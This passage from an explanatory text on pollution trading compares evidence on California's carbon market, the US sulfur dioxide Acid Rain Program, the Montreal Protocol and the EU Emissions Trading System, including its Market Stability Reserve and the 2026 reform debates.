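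Because shares could be traded, the Crown could provide this remedy by buying them from willing sellers instead of confiscating them or dismantling the system, but taxpayers had to pay for rights the state had just given away. Some Māori opposed the deal because it ended rights that their own tribes had never agreed to give up. They took their case to the UN Human Rights Committee, which in 2000 found no violation. Parliament didn't pass a law dividing the assets among the tribes until 2004, after long disputes over whether each tribe's share should depend on its population or the length of its coastline.

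### Local pollution in California

A cap on carbon dioxide limits total emissions but not emissions in any particular neighbourhood. The gas does no local harm, but the chimneys that release it usually release soot and nitrogen oxides as well. In the two-plant example, equal cuts would leave each plant emitting 60 tonnes, while trade leaves Plant B emitting 80. If soot falls in proportion to carbon dioxide, B's neighbours breathe a third more of B's soot than they would under equal cuts, though a fifth less than before the scheme. An auction wouldn't help them, because B would buy the same 80 allowances.

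California's carbon market, which opened in 2013, has become the main test. *Carbon Trading, Co-Pollutants, and Environmental Equity* (Cushing and colleagues, 2018) compared emissions from regulated plants in 2011–2012 with those in 2013–2015. It found that 52% of the plants emitted more greenhouse gas on average after trading began. Neighbourhoods where nearby plants' emissions of greenhouse gases and local pollutants rose had higher shares of poor residents and people of colour than neighbourhoods where greenhouse gas emissions fell.

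In *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?*, Hernandez-Cortes and Meng (2020) asked what would have happened without the market. The scheme covers plants that emitted at least 25,000 tonnes in any year from 2009 to 2012, so they compared these plants with smaller ones outside it, before and after 2013. They then modelled wind and terrain, simulating more than two million paths, to work out where the pollution went.

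In the final, 2023 version of their study, Hernandez-Cortes and Meng estimate that the market cut emissions of greenhouse gases, soot and nitrogen oxides by 3–9% a year between 2012 and 2017 at industrial plants not covered by other climate rules. The pollution gap between disadvantaged areas and other areas narrowed by 6–10% a year. In an earlier version, they found that the gap had been widening before 2013 and by 2017 had only returned to roughly its 2008 level. The gap narrowed most in the Central Valley but widened for a few disadvantaged areas of Los Angeles County.

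Both studies could be right. Emissions at many plants may have risen as the economy recovered from the recession, but by less than they would have without the market.

| | Cushing and colleagues | Hernandez-Cortes and Meng |
|---|---|---|
| Years after trading began | 2013–2015 | 2013–2017 |
| Comparison | the same plants before trading | smaller plants outside the scheme |
| Who is exposed | people living near a plant | people downwind, according to the model |
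| Local pollution | rose more often near poor residents and people of colour | gap narrowed because of the market |

The later study is better evidence about what trading caused, since Cushing and colleagues had no comparison group. Its results also became unstable when circles drawn around each plant replaced the wind model. But it assumes that, without trading, emissions from large and small plants would have followed their earlier trends after 2013, and the earlier period included a deep recession. In a 2022 report, California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment also found that disadvantaged communities had gained most from falling emissions, and that a wide gap remained between them and other communities.

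The average improvement did not help the parts of Los Angeles where the gap grew. When California extended its carbon market in 2017, it also passed AB 617, a companion law that requires air monitoring and plans to cut pollution in heavily polluted communities. A limit on soot at each plant would protect the neighbours more directly, and plants could still trade carbon allowances as long as they met the limit. But the limit would rule out some of the cheapest trades, so meeting the carbon cap would cost more.

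## What the sulfur dioxide market and the Montreal Protocol achieved

Supporters of caps most often point to two successes. American power plants emit about 95% less sulfur dioxide than in 1990, and under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the world has almost stopped using the main chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Cheap, low-sulfur coal from Wyoming, later regulations and a shift away from coal also contributed much to the fall in sulfur dioxide, which is usually credited to cap-and-trade. The Montreal Protocol relied on falling limits and allowed very little trading between countries.

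### The Acid Rain Program

Sulfur dioxide from burning coal turns into sulfuric acid in the air and comes down as acid rain. Part of the problem came from an earlier attempt to clean the air. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) describes how power companies met the local air standards of the 1970s by building more than 400 tall chimneys, which carried the gas tens or hundreds of miles downwind.

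Congress responded with the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. Title IV created a market in sulfur dioxide allowances, known as the Acid Rain Program, to bring yearly emissions 10 million tons below their 1980 level. (These are US tons, about a tenth lighter than metric tonnes.) Phase I ran from 1995 to 1999 and covered the 263 dirtiest generating units, almost all of them east of the Mississippi. Phase II began in 2000 and covered about 3,200 units, nearly every fossil-fuel power plant in the mainland United States. It capped their emissions at 8.95 million tons a year, with no end date and no further cuts.

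The government gave away nearly all the allowances. In Phase II, a unit's yearly allocation was 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide for every million British thermal units (Btu) of heat in the fuel it had burned per year in 1985–87. A unit that had burned 10 trillion Btu a year therefore got 6,000 allowances, enough to emit 12 million pounds. Because those years were already over, no company could get more allowances by polluting more, which is one of the conditions of Montgomery's proof. Free allocation also looked less likely to produce the windfalls that later occurred in Europe. In 1990 regulators based American electricity prices on power companies' costs, so Congress could assume that customers would benefit from the free allowances.

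Nobody had credible estimates of how much the public would benefit from different caps. According to Schmalensee and Stavins, lawmakers aimed roughly for the point beyond which further cuts would become much more expensive, and for cuts large enough to satisfy environmental groups and keep a campaign promise by President George H. W. Bush.

### What brought emissions down

Power plants' sulfur dioxide emissions fell 36%, from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, while electricity generation from coal rose 25%. Emissions in 2004 were legally above the cap because companies had cut more than required in Phase I and banked the spare allowances. Emissions reached the long-term goal of 8.95 million tons in 2007. With continuous monitors on the chimneys and a fine of $2,000 for each excess ton, almost every plant complied. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Program Compliance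 and Market Activity* (2023) shows that every facility held enough allowances in 2022.

Some of this would have happened anyway. Coal from the Powder River Basin, in Wyoming and Montana, is the cheapest in the country to mine and has the least sulfur, but most power plants are far away. Laws passed in 1976 and 1980 let railways set their own freight rates, and the average cost of hauling this coal to power plants in the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Plants began switching to it because it was cheap. Emissions from the units the program would later cover were already falling between 1985 and 1993.

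Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the cuts in the early years to railway deregulation and two-thirds to the program. Most of the program's share also came from changing coal. Among the Phase I units, those that mainly switched to low-sulfur coal or blended it in achieved 59% of the reductions, while those that installed scrubbers, which wash sulfur out of the chimney gas, achieved 28%. Plants made these cuts at a time when reducing sulfur had become unusually cheap.

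### What trading saved

The program saved money by letting each plant choose how to cut its emissions and by letting companies trade allowances. Only trading needs a market. A rule setting the same maximum emission rate for every plant would also have let companies switch to low-sulfur coal, but a rule requiring scrubbers at every plant would not have. Schmalensee and Stavins report estimates of the savings over conventional regulation ranging from 15% to 90%. The range is wide partly because the savings depend on which rule the program is compared with.

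Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, estimated the savings from trading in Phase II. Using 2002 data on 761 coal-fired units, they built a statistical model of which coal each unit bought and whether it had a scrubber, then predicted what the same units would have done under a uniform emission rate that gave the same total emissions. They estimated that the actual program cost about $200 million less that year, in 1995 dollars. Earlier studies had forecast Phase II savings of $784 million and $1.92 billion a year.

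Chan and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. The units they studied emitted 40% more than their allowances for 2002 and covered the difference with purchased and banked allowances, so the uniform rate in the comparison was fairly lenient. Trading saves more when the limit is tight. The model also leaves out the benefits of banking. But an earlier study they cite found that the program cost slightly more than a uniform rate would have in 1995 and 1996, when companies were new to the market and state regulators sometimes discouraged them from using it. Trading probably saved money, but less than its early supporters expected.

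Trading also moved the pollution. Chan and colleagues compared actual health damage in 2002 with what it would have been if every unit had emitted only what its own allowances permitted, including any it had drawn from its bank. Damage was $2.1 billion, or about 1.8%, higher with trading, because plants in thinly populated areas west of the Mississippi had sold allowances to plants in the Midwest and East, where many more people breathed the smoke. This figure covers all the plants in the program, while the $200 million covers only 761 units, so subtracting one from the other can't show that trading did net harm. Compared with a uniform rate, trading left health damage from the 761 units $170 million lower. Schmalensee and Stavins report that trading created no significant "hot spots", meaning places with unacceptably high concentrations. The two findings can both be true, since a slight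 increase in pollution over a large population can do a lot of damage in total without creating a hot spot.

### The cap was too loose

Reducing acid rain turned out to be a fairly small benefit of cutting sulfur dioxide, because lakes and forests recovered more slowly than scientists had expected. The larger benefit was to human health. Sulfur dioxide forms fine particles that people breathe deep into their lungs, and during the 1990s researchers found strong evidence that these particles kill people. Schmalensee and Stavins estimated the program's benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, more than 95% of it from better health, and its costs at $0.5 billion to $2 billion. Some studies from around 1990 had predicted that benefits would roughly equal costs.

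This is a great success, but it also shows that the cap was too high. If the benefits came from a cut of about 10 million tons, even the low estimate works out to $5,900 a ton, while an allowance cost $273 at EPA's yearly auction in 2004. The $5,900 is an average, so the benefit of cutting one more ton could have been different, but the gap is so wide that the benefits of a much tighter cap would almost certainly have exceeded its costs. Regulators could see from the allowance price for years that further cuts were cheap, but Title IV gave EPA no authority to change the cap.

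### How the allowances became worthless

President George W. Bush proposed a tighter cap in 2002, but the bill failed in committee in March 2005. EPA then tried to get the same result under its existing powers. Its Clean Air Interstate Rule required power plants in states whose pollution drifted across their borders to surrender two extra allowances for every ton they emitted, which in effect shrank the cap by two-thirds. Companies could save their old allowances for use under the new rule, so the price of allowances rose well before the rule took effect, to $703 at the 2005 auction and above $1,200 later in the year. Hurricanes and damaged railway tracks also pushed up the price by disrupting supplies of natural gas and low-sulfur coal.

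North Carolina, several other states and some power companies sued. The Clean Air Act requires each state to stop its emissions from interfering with another state's efforts to meet air standards, but under unlimited trading a plant upwind of North Carolina could buy allowances and keep emitting. On 11 July 2008 a federal appeals court struck down the rule, and the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day. In December the court let the rule stay in force until EPA could write a replacement. The court had identified a real weakness in a national market for a pollutant that does different amounts of damage in different places, though economists tend to regret the ruling.

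In 2011 EPA finalised the replacement, the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, which survived court challenges and took effect in 2015. It set a separate limit for each state, restricted trading across state lines and used new allowances. The original allowances could be used only in the original program, whose cap was by then far above what plants emitted. According to Power Magazine, the market was still worth $2.9 billion at the end of 2008, at an average of $179 an allowance. The same number of allowances would be worth about $160,000 at the 2025 price.

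| Year | Power-plant emissions (million tons) | Price at EPA's auction that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 10.2 | $273 |
| 2008 | 7.6 | $390 (before the ruling) |
| 2010 | 5.1 | $36.20 |
| 2025 | 0.7 (coal plants only) | $0.01 |

The 2010 price comes from EPA's *2010 SO2 Allowance Auction*. EPA's *2011 SO2 Allowance Auction* lists a price of $2.00, and by 2012 allowances sold for 56 cents. In EPA's *2025 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2025), a single bidder bought all 250,000 allowances on offer for $2,500. Nobody bid in March 2026, according to EPA's *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2026).

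Emissions kept falling while the market collapsed. Plants covered by the Acid Rain Program emitted 936,000 tons in 2021, according to EPA's *2021 Power Sector Programs* (2023). For 2023, EPA (2024) gives 650,000 tons from plants in the old and new programs together, 96% less than power plants emitted in 1990. More than half of that decline happened below the 8.95 million tons that the original cap allowed, so the original cap can't have forced that part. Later rules, including some based on trading, contributed to the decline, as did the switch from coal to gas. EPA attributes the fall between 2022 and 2023 mainly to changes in the fuel mix and better efficiency, as coal generation dropped by 18% that year.

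In 2025 the trend reversed. Coal plants' emissions rose 18%, from about 597,000 tons to 705,000, according to EPA data analyzed in Reilly (2026), *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*. Coal generation had grown by 13%, partly to meet rising demand for electricity. One Texas plant attributes about 12,500 extra tons to a faulty monitor, which would explain only about an eighth of the increase. This is a single year, and emissions were still far lower than a decade earlier. But if the rise continues, the original cap will not stop it, because coal plants could emit twelve times as much as they did in 2025 and still be within it.

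### How the Montreal Protocol counts chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They drift up into the stratosphere, where they release chlorine that destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from much of the sun's ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit how much of these chemicals each country produced and how much it consumed. The treaty calculates consumption from supply:

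consumption = production + imports − exports

Each chemical counts according to its ozone-depleting potential, which is how much ozone a tonne of it destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11. Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11, exports 200 of them and imports 500 tonnes of CFC-113, which has a potential of 0.8. Its consumption is

1 × (1,000 − 200) + 0.8 × 500 = 1,200 weighted tonnes.

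If the country has to halve this, it could stop importing CFC-113, which removes 400 weighted tonnes, and use 200 tonnes less CFC-11. Or it could keep the CFC-113 and cut CFC-11 by 600 tonnes. The weights let a government make the cheapest cuts among similar chemicals, much as trading lets companies find the cheapest cuts among plants. However, the treaty sets separate limits for different groups of chemicals, so extra cuts in CFCs don't entitle a country to use more of the halons found in fire extinguishers.

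Counting supply is much easier than measuring leaks from every refrigerator, because relatively few factories make these chemicals and most of the remaining supply passes through customs. But the formula doesn't measure emissions. A refrigerator built in 1985 may release its CFCs in 2005, long after the country's consumption has fallen to zero. The production figure also leaves out anything that a factory turns entirely into another chemical. This use, called feedstock, has since become a problem.

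Each government decides how to stay within its limits. The United States divided its limits into tradable allowances for companies, based on the amount of CFCs each had made or imported in 1986. Shrinking supplies made CFCs more expensive, which would have given those companies a windfall, so Congress also taxed the chemicals. Trading played some part in the phase-out, but within countries and under limits that would soon fall to zero.

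### Limits that fall towards zero

The original treaty would only have halved CFC use in rich countries by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They could move quickly because the treaty lets them vote to tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers, and the result binds every member. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

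| Chemicals | Developed countries | Most developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | frozen in 1989, cut by 75% in 1994, ended in 1996 | frozen in 1999, cut by 50% in 2005 and 85% in 2007, ended in 2010 |
| HCFCs, the first substitutes | frozen in 1996, cut by 75% in 2010, almost ended in 2020 | frozen in 2013, cut by 35% in 2020 and 67.5% in 2025, to end almost completely in 2030 |
| HFCs, the next substitutes | cut by 10% in 2019 and 40% in 2024, to reach 85% in 2036 | frozen in 2024, to fall by 10% in 2029 and 80% in 2045 |

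Developing countries got later deadlines because they had used little of the chemicals and done little of the damage. Their CFC limits depended on what they consumed between 1995 and 1997, years that were still ahead when the treaty took effect, so a government could get a higher limit by letting consumption grow. The treaty restrained this a little, since a developing country qualified for the later deadlines only if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person. The Acid Rain Program avoided the problem by using years that had already passed.

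Developing countries had later deadlines, but they still needed money for new factories. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' extra costs of giving up the chemicals. An executive committee manages the fund, and UN agencies, the World Bank and individual donor governments carry out the projects, according to *Expanding the Watch*, by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). As in the sulfur market, money goes where cuts are cheap or badly needed, but the donors get no extra right to pollute in return.

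### Transfers and trade bans

The Montreal Protocol allows some transfers between countries. A member may give part of its production limit to another if their combined production stays within their combined limits and they notify the treaty's secretariat. If two countries may each produce 500 weighted tonnes and one needs only 400, the other may produce 600. Governments wanted this option so that companies could close small, inefficient factories and concentrate production elsewhere. Countries may transfer consumption limits only if both are developed, only for HCFCs, and only if the country giving up its share had used very little CFC in 1989. EU countries may also meet their consumption limits jointly. These rules don't create a market like the one for sulfur allowances, where any company could buy from any other.

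Limits on the members could have driven production to countries outside the treaty. To prevent this, members banned imports of CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. A country that stayed out lost access to most of the world's suppliers and customers, and this loss grew with each new member. Every country eventually joined. The bans and the treaty's funding probably both helped a great deal, but they were introduced at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

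### The Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs and HCFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. They don't harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so in October 2016 the members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to bring them under the treaty too. The formula for consumption is the same, except that each chemical is weighted by how much it warms the planet. HFC-134a, common in car air conditioners, has a weight of 1,430 and HFC-32 a weight of 675, so a country that replaces the first with the same amount of the second uses less than half as much of its limit.

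Unlike the limits on CFCs, these stop short of zero, at 15% or 20% of the starting level. A few hot countries, including India, Pakistan and the Gulf states, don't have to freeze their consumption until 2028. By September 2025, 164 parties had ratified the amendment, according to WMO. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports that the 2022 scientific assessment estimated the amendment would avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, which would be considerable for a single group of chemicals. Most of that depends on developing countries making their cuts in the 2030s and 2040s.

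### The state of the ozone layer

Ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since declined by about a third relative to their levels before the ozone hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The decline is slow because CFCs last for decades in the air and old equipment still leaks them. If countries keep to current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 everywhere else, according to the 2022 assessment. The next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

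The ozone hole, a severe thinning that opens over Antarctica each southern spring, varies a lot with the weather. In 2025 it was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, on 29 September, 36.7 million tons of ozone were missing, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010 (WMO, 2026). NOAA (2026) attributes the greater losses in 2026 to the weather and describes the long-term recovery as still on track. The falling concentrations of the chemicals the treaty restricts are better evidence of whether it is working than the ozone hole in any single year.

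The main worry now is ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstock. Negotiators exempted them from the treaty on the assumption that only about 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these emissions are delaying the ozone layer's recovery. Together with spacecraft debris, they could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

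The exemption also gives a rough way to judge what the limits achieved. Every country joined the treaty, so nobody can compare members with non-members, but some of the same chemicals had both restricted and exempt uses. Countries almost eliminated the restricted uses, apart from a spell of illegal CFC-11 production in China, while the exempt uses are still large enough to matter. The uses differ in other ways, and refrigerator makers may have found substitutes more easily than chemical plants did. Even so, industry is unlikely to have given up these chemicals for its own reasons only in the uses that the treaty restricted.

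### A lasting cap and a disappearing one

The saving from trading grows as a cap tightens, then shrinks to nothing as the cap approaches zero. The two plants from earlier emit 100 tonnes each before any cap. With a cap of 120 tonnes, trading saves them €800 compared with equal cuts. With a cap of 40, equal cuts of 80 tonnes each would cost €12,800. If Plant A instead stops emitting and Plant B cuts only 60 tonnes, the total is €10,400, so trading saves €2,400. Plant A then has nothing left to cut, so B has to make every further cut. With a cap of 20 the saving falls to €1,600, and with a cap of zero both plants have to cut everything, so trading saves nothing. In a phase-out, trading can therefore lower costs only in the years before the end date. Restricting trading probably lost the Montreal Protocol some savings, but fewer than the same restrictions would have lost the Acid Rain Program,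 which had a permanent cap.

Allowances that everybody expects to expire also avoid much of the dispute over property rights. An American power company could treat its yearly allowances as a lasting asset, and holders lost billions of dollars when the rules changed. A CFC maker in 1992 knew that its allowances would run out within a few years, so it had good reason to spend money on developing a substitute and little reason to expect that lobbying would preserve their value for long.

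The greatest practical difference was how easily each scheme could be tightened. When scientists found that fine particles were deadly, EPA had no authority to lower the sulfur cap and Congress was unwilling to do it. EPA's attempt to cut emissions further without a new law ended up wrecking the market. When the ozone hole proved worse than expected, the Montreal Protocol's members brought forward the end of CFCs twice in five years. They were partly lucky, because chemical companies had substitutes ready and could profit from selling them. But the treaty had also included a way to tighten the limits from the start.

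A phase-out suits only things that people can do without. Nobody wants a fishery with a total allowable catch (TAC) of zero forever, or a river from which no farm may ever draw water. Fisheries and rivers need caps that last and that change with the fish stock or the rainfall.

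## What the EU Emissions Trading System achieved

Companies in the EU Emissions Trading System trade allowances freely, as American power companies did, and the cap is meant to fall to zero, as the limits on CFCs did. The system covers power stations, heavy industry, shipping and flights within Europe, which together produce about 40% of the EU's emissions. Dwyer (2026) reports in *Q&A*, an explainer for the climate website Carbon Brief, that emissions in these sectors have halved since the system opened in 2005. For much of that time, however, companies had more allowances than they needed.

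### How governments set the cap

In the trial phase, from 2005 to 2007, each government decided how many allowances its companies would get, and the cap was the total of these national plans. Almost all the allowances were free. Few governments had reliable records of what individual plants emitted, so they relied on estimates from the companies, which could get more allowances by overestimating.

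An allowance cost about €30 in April 2006. Then the first verified figures showed that plants had emitted about 4% less in 2005 than their allowances permitted, and the price halved within weeks. It kept falling because companies couldn't bank allowances for use after 2007, so spare ones would soon be useless. By the end of 2007, an allowance sold for a few cents.

For 2008–2012 the European Commission, the EU's executive, cut back the national plans until total allowances were about 6.5% below 2005 emissions. It also let companies bank unused allowances. The financial crisis then reduced factories' output and emissions, but governments had already fixed the number of allowances for five years. Companies also handed in more than a billion cheap credits from projects abroad in place of allowances. By 2013 the surplus was about 2 billion allowances, more than a year's emissions, and the price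 had fallen from nearly €30 in 2008 to below €5.

Banking kept the price above zero this time, since a company with no use for an allowance in 2013 might need it in 2020. But it also carried the surplus forward, so a cap that was too loose in one phase loosened the caps in later phases too.

Since 2013 there has been a single EU cap that falls every year.

| Years | How the EU set the cap | Yearly fall |
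|---|---|---|
| 2005–2007 | total of national plans | none |
| 2008–2012 | total of national plans, after cuts by the Commission | none |
| 2013–2020 | single EU cap | 1.74% |
| 2021–2023 | single EU cap | 2.2% |
| 2024–2027 | single EU cap | 4.3% |
| from 2028 | single EU cap | 4.4% |

These percentages are calculated from a fixed starting quantity, not the previous year's cap, so a given rate lowers the cap by the same number of allowances each year. The cap fell by 43 million a year at 2.2% and will fall by about 86 million a year at 4.4%. If the 4.4% rate continued after 2030, the EU would issue its last new allowances around 2039.

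### The Market Stability Reserve

The EU dealt with the surplus through the Market Stability Reserve (MSR), which began operating in 2019. Each year the Commission counts the allowances in circulation, meaning those outside the reserve that companies could still use. The count determines how many allowances the EU withholds from auctions over the next twelve months.

If more than 1,096 million allowances are in circulation, the EU withholds a number equal to 24% of that total. At the end of 2024 about 1,148 million were in circulation, so it withheld about 276 million. Between 833 million and 1,096 million, it withholds only the excess over 833 million. Both rules give 263 million at the upper threshold, so there is no sudden jump. Between 400 million and 833 million, the EU does nothing, and below 400 million it releases 100 million from the reserve. The 24% rate is double the original 12%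 and lasts until the end of 2030.

If withheld allowances can return to the market later, withholding them only delays emissions. Since 2023 the EU has therefore cancelled (or "invalidated") some of the allowances in the reserve. Under the rule that applied from 2024, it cancelled all allowances in the reserve above 400 million. By the end of 2024 it had cancelled about 3.2 billion allowances, more than twice that year's cap.

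The EU adopted invalidation and the 24% rate in 2018, and companies responded before either took effect. The allowance price rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021, to more than €80, and briefly passed €100 in February 2023. Tougher climate targets also pushed it up, so the reserve explains only part of the rise. In 2025 the price was mostly between €60 and €85.

### When one company's cut frees allowances for another

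Under a fixed cap, a government that forces one company to cut more may not reduce total emissions. In the two-plant example, suppose the government orders Plant A to cut 70 tonnes instead of 60. Plant A needs 10 fewer allowances, so Plant B buys them and cuts only 10 tonnes instead of 20. Total emissions are still 120 tonnes. The price of an allowance falls from €60 to €30, but the total cost of the cuts rises from €2,400 to €2,600.

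Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one side raises the other. It was long the standard objection to national climate policies such as closing coal plants early or subsidising wind power. Those policies didn't reduce emissions under the existing cap, though they might make it easier for politicians to agree on a lower one later.

Perino (2018), in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed*, explained how cancelling allowances in the reserve can make extra emissions cuts last. Suppose a company cuts one extra tonne and leaves one extra allowance in circulation. As long as more than 833 million allowances are in circulation, the reserve absorbs 24% of what remains of that allowance each year. After five years, about 75% of it (1 − 0.76⁵) is in the reserve, where the EU can cancel it, making most of the cut permanent. Once the total in circulation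 falls below 833 million, the reserve takes in nothing, and an extra cut again frees an allowance for someone else.

The same mechanism can make a policy backfire. If a government announces in 2026 that it will close its coal plants in 2036, companies expect allowances to be cheaper in the 2030s. They have less reason to bank allowances now, so they use more. Fewer allowances then remain in circulation, so the reserve takes in fewer and the EU cancels fewer. Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2021) showed in *An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox* that total emissions can rise as a result. A government can avoid this by cancelling some of its own allowances when it closes a power station, which EU law has permitted since 2018.

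### How much the system cut emissions

Emissions under the system have halved since 2005, but over the same period wind and solar power became much cheaper, governments subsidised them, and there was a deep recession. Researchers have tried to separate the system's effect from these other influences by comparing emitters it covers with emitters it doesn't.

In *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*, Bayer and Aklin (2020) used emissions from uncovered sectors of the economy to predict what the covered ones would have emitted without the system. They estimated that it prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of the EU's total emissions. This is surprising because allowances were cheap and plentiful at the time. Bayer and Aklin suggest that companies cut emissions because they expected the EU to make allowances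 scarcer, which it later did. The comparison is fairly rough, though, because a recession may affect a covered sector such as steelmaking very differently from an uncovered one such as farming.

Comparing individual plants or companies avoids part of this problem. Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans (2023), in *The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system*, matched covered plants in France, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom with similar plants outside the system. The system cut emissions by about 10% between 2005 and 2012. They found no significant loss of jobs or profits in data on companies from many more countries.

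*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2025) compared French manufacturers covered by the system with similar companies outside it. The covered companies cut their emissions by 14–16% relative to the others, with no detectable fall in output or employment. The cuts came from investment in cleaner production, and the study found no sign that companies had shifted polluting production to uncovered firms.

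Most estimates show a modest fall in emissions. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2024) pooled 80 evaluations of 21 carbon taxes and markets around the world. Where the effect was statistically significant, emissions fell by 5% to 21%, or by 4% to 15% after correcting for journals' preference for striking results. The average reduction for the EU system was around 7%.

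According to Dwyer, a recent analysis from the London School of Economics found that the system contributed to a 41% reduction in industrial emissions in 2021–2023, or about 800 million tonnes a year. Bayer and Aklin's estimate works out to about 130 million a year. A larger effect is plausible in the later period because allowances cost several times more. But if 800 million tonnes is 41%, emissions without the system would have been about 1.95 billion tonnes a year, not far below their 2005 level. It's hard to believe that cheap wind and solar power would have made so little difference on their own.

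The studies of individual plants and companies mostly cover years when allowances were cheap and most manufacturers got them free. They are good evidence that a low carbon price reduces emissions without obvious damage to companies, but much weaker evidence of what a price of €80 would do, or of the effect on a steelmaker of paying for every tonne it emits.

Cutting emissions in one year did not guarantee a lasting reduction, because a company that emitted less in 2012 could bank its spare allowances and use them to emit more in 2022. The cuts that these studies measured lasted only to the extent that the EU later cancelled the surplus allowances, so cancelling them may have done as much for the climate as the trading did.

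### The 2026 dispute over invalidation

Energy in Europe was expensive in early 2026, and in March ten countries, including Italy, Hungary and Poland, called the system an "existential risk" for key industries. Italy had earlier asked the EU to suspend the system. On 1 April the Commission proposed to stop invalidating allowances in the reserve and keep them in case of future shortages.

In September, national governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, agreed on a compromise that would suspend invalidation until the end of 2030 and then cancel only allowances above 800 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026). On 20 October the Council and the European Parliament agreed instead to keep invalidation and raise the threshold from 400 million to 700 million, according to the same newspaper's *EU tightens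 carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*, and the Council had already promised to accept the text.

If the reserve holds 400 million allowances and takes in another 288 million, the EU cancels all 288 million under the old rule. Under the new one it cancels none, because the total of 688 million is still below the threshold, but it will cancel most of the next year's intake. The deal therefore saves up to 300 million allowances once, whereas the Commission's version would have saved every allowance the reserve took in. The saved allowances cannot return to the market until circulation falls below the threshold for releases, probably in the 2030s.

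### A slower fall in the cap

The larger argument is about the cap. On 17 July the Commission proposed to lower it by 3.7% a year in 2031–2035 and by only 1.7% a year from 2036, so that the EU would keep issuing allowances into the 2040s. The proposal would also raise the cap by 250 million allowances to match carbon dioxide that companies capture from the air or from burning plant material and store permanently. ICAP, a forum for governments that run carbon markets, describes these plans in *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026).

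Compared with keeping the 4.4% rate, the slower path adds about 1.3 billion allowances by 2040. This is close to the 1.4 billion tonnes of extra emissions estimated by Michael Bloss, a Green member of Parliament. WWF's estimate is 2 billion tonnes. The gap keeps widening after 2040, because under the 4.4% rate there would be no new allowances by then.

The Commission also wants the reserve to react more gently from 2028.

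| Allowances in circulation | Rule in force | Proposal for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 million | withhold 288 million | withhold 144 million |
| 1,000 million | withhold 167 million | withhold 120 million |
| 600 million | no change | no change |
| 350 million | release 100 million | release 50 million |
| 250 million | release 100 million | release 100 million |

The 12% rate would remove surplus allowances from the market more slowly. From 2029 the thresholds would shrink by 4% a year. This makes sense as emissions fall, because a stock of 833 million allowances is a much bigger cushion when companies emit 500 million tonnes a year than when they emit 1,300 million. The Commission would also include past demand from airlines, which would lower the count for 2027 by about 173 million and probably make releases start earlier.

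Parliament's environment committee adopted its position on 7 December by 54 votes to 31. It wants the cap to fall by 3.8% a year in 2031–2033, 3.7% in 2034–2035, 2.7% in 2036–2038 and 1.7% in 2039–2040, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back stricter carbon trading rules, split with Commission's vision for 2030* (2026). By 2040 this would mean nearly 300 million fewer allowances than under the Commission's plan, but still about a billion more than if the cap kept falling at its present rate. In exchange, industry would get significantly more of its allowances free, according to EUbusiness' *MEPs want compromise on EU plan for carbon market after 2030* (2026). The full Parliament was due to vote later in December, and Euronews' *EU carbon market reform survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion* (2026) suggests the result was uncertain.

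The Council had not agreed on a position on the cap by early December. At a ministers' meeting on 12 October, Spain defended a demanding path against calls for flexibility, according to Europa Press' *España defiende mantener la ambición del mercado europeo de CO2* (2026). France and others had wanted the cap to fall more slowly even before the Commission proposed this. EU leaders hope for a final agreement by the end of March 2027.

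Industry argues that the easy cuts have been made. Power companies could replace coal with gas, wind and solar, but a steel or chemical plant may need new equipment and a lot of affordable clean electricity, while its foreign competitors often pay no carbon price. The Commission agrees that cutting the cap at today's rate after 2030 is not "realistic". It says the slower path still fits the EU's legal target of cutting net emissions by 90% between 1990 and 2040, partly because the law now allows some foreign credits to count. Under the proposal, if good credits don't become available, the cap would fall by 2.7% a year from 2036 instead of 1.7%.

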